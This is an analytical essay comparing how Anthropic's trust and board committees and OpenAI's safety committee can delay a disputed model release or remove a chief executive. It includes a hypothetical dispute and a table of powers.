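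Anthropic's trust can't dismiss the chief executive, a company spokesperson said shortly after OpenAI's crisis, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no direct power to do so in the prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that the trust doesn't manage daily operations. Its published powers do not appear to include halting a release.

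Suppose the trustees learn on Monday that Anthropic's chief executive and its safety officer disagree about whether a model passed its review, and the model is due out on Thursday. The trustees can call the directors they elected and ask them to look into it. If a majority of the directors agrees, the board can hold the release that day. If the directors refuse, the trustees have to replace them. They would need to agree to do so, find people willing to serve and give them time to understand the dispute. That would probably take weeks, and the model would be out before the new directors first met.

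| Power | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one release | Yes | Only by persuading or replacing directors |
| Require safeguards | Yes | Only by persuading or replacing directors |
| Order an investigation | Yes, at least by demanding reports | Only by persuading or replacing directors |
| Remove the chief executive | No, but the full Foundation board can replace the directors who can | No, but it can replace a majority of the directors who can |

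Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). This committee is the natural place to send a disputed account. If it can halt a release itself, Anthropic has something close to the SSC, but if it can only advise the full board, a quick decision depends on reaching enough directors.

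Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign in 2023 to reverse their directors' decision, while Anthropic's could help reverse one by voting. This power protects the company if the trustees make a bad mistake, but it also gives the final decision to the founders and employees, many of whom would want the release to go ahead. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given how little it can do about any one model.

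Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's, must also weigh stockholders' financial interests in a safety decision, so a director who wants to delay a model's release has a simpler case to make at OpenAI. Still, Anthropic has warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, so a delay shouldn't surprise them.

OpenAI has the better arrangement for handling a single disputed release, provided that its unpublished contract matches the public description. Anthropic's trust may be better for dealing with a chief executive who repeatedly misleads the directors, because the trustees have no financial stake and don't sit on the company's board. Still, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap in 2023 that something like OpenAI's crisis could happen at Anthropic too. Anthropic could reduce that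 risk by letting either member of its safety and risk committee hold a release for a few days while the committee gets the review record.
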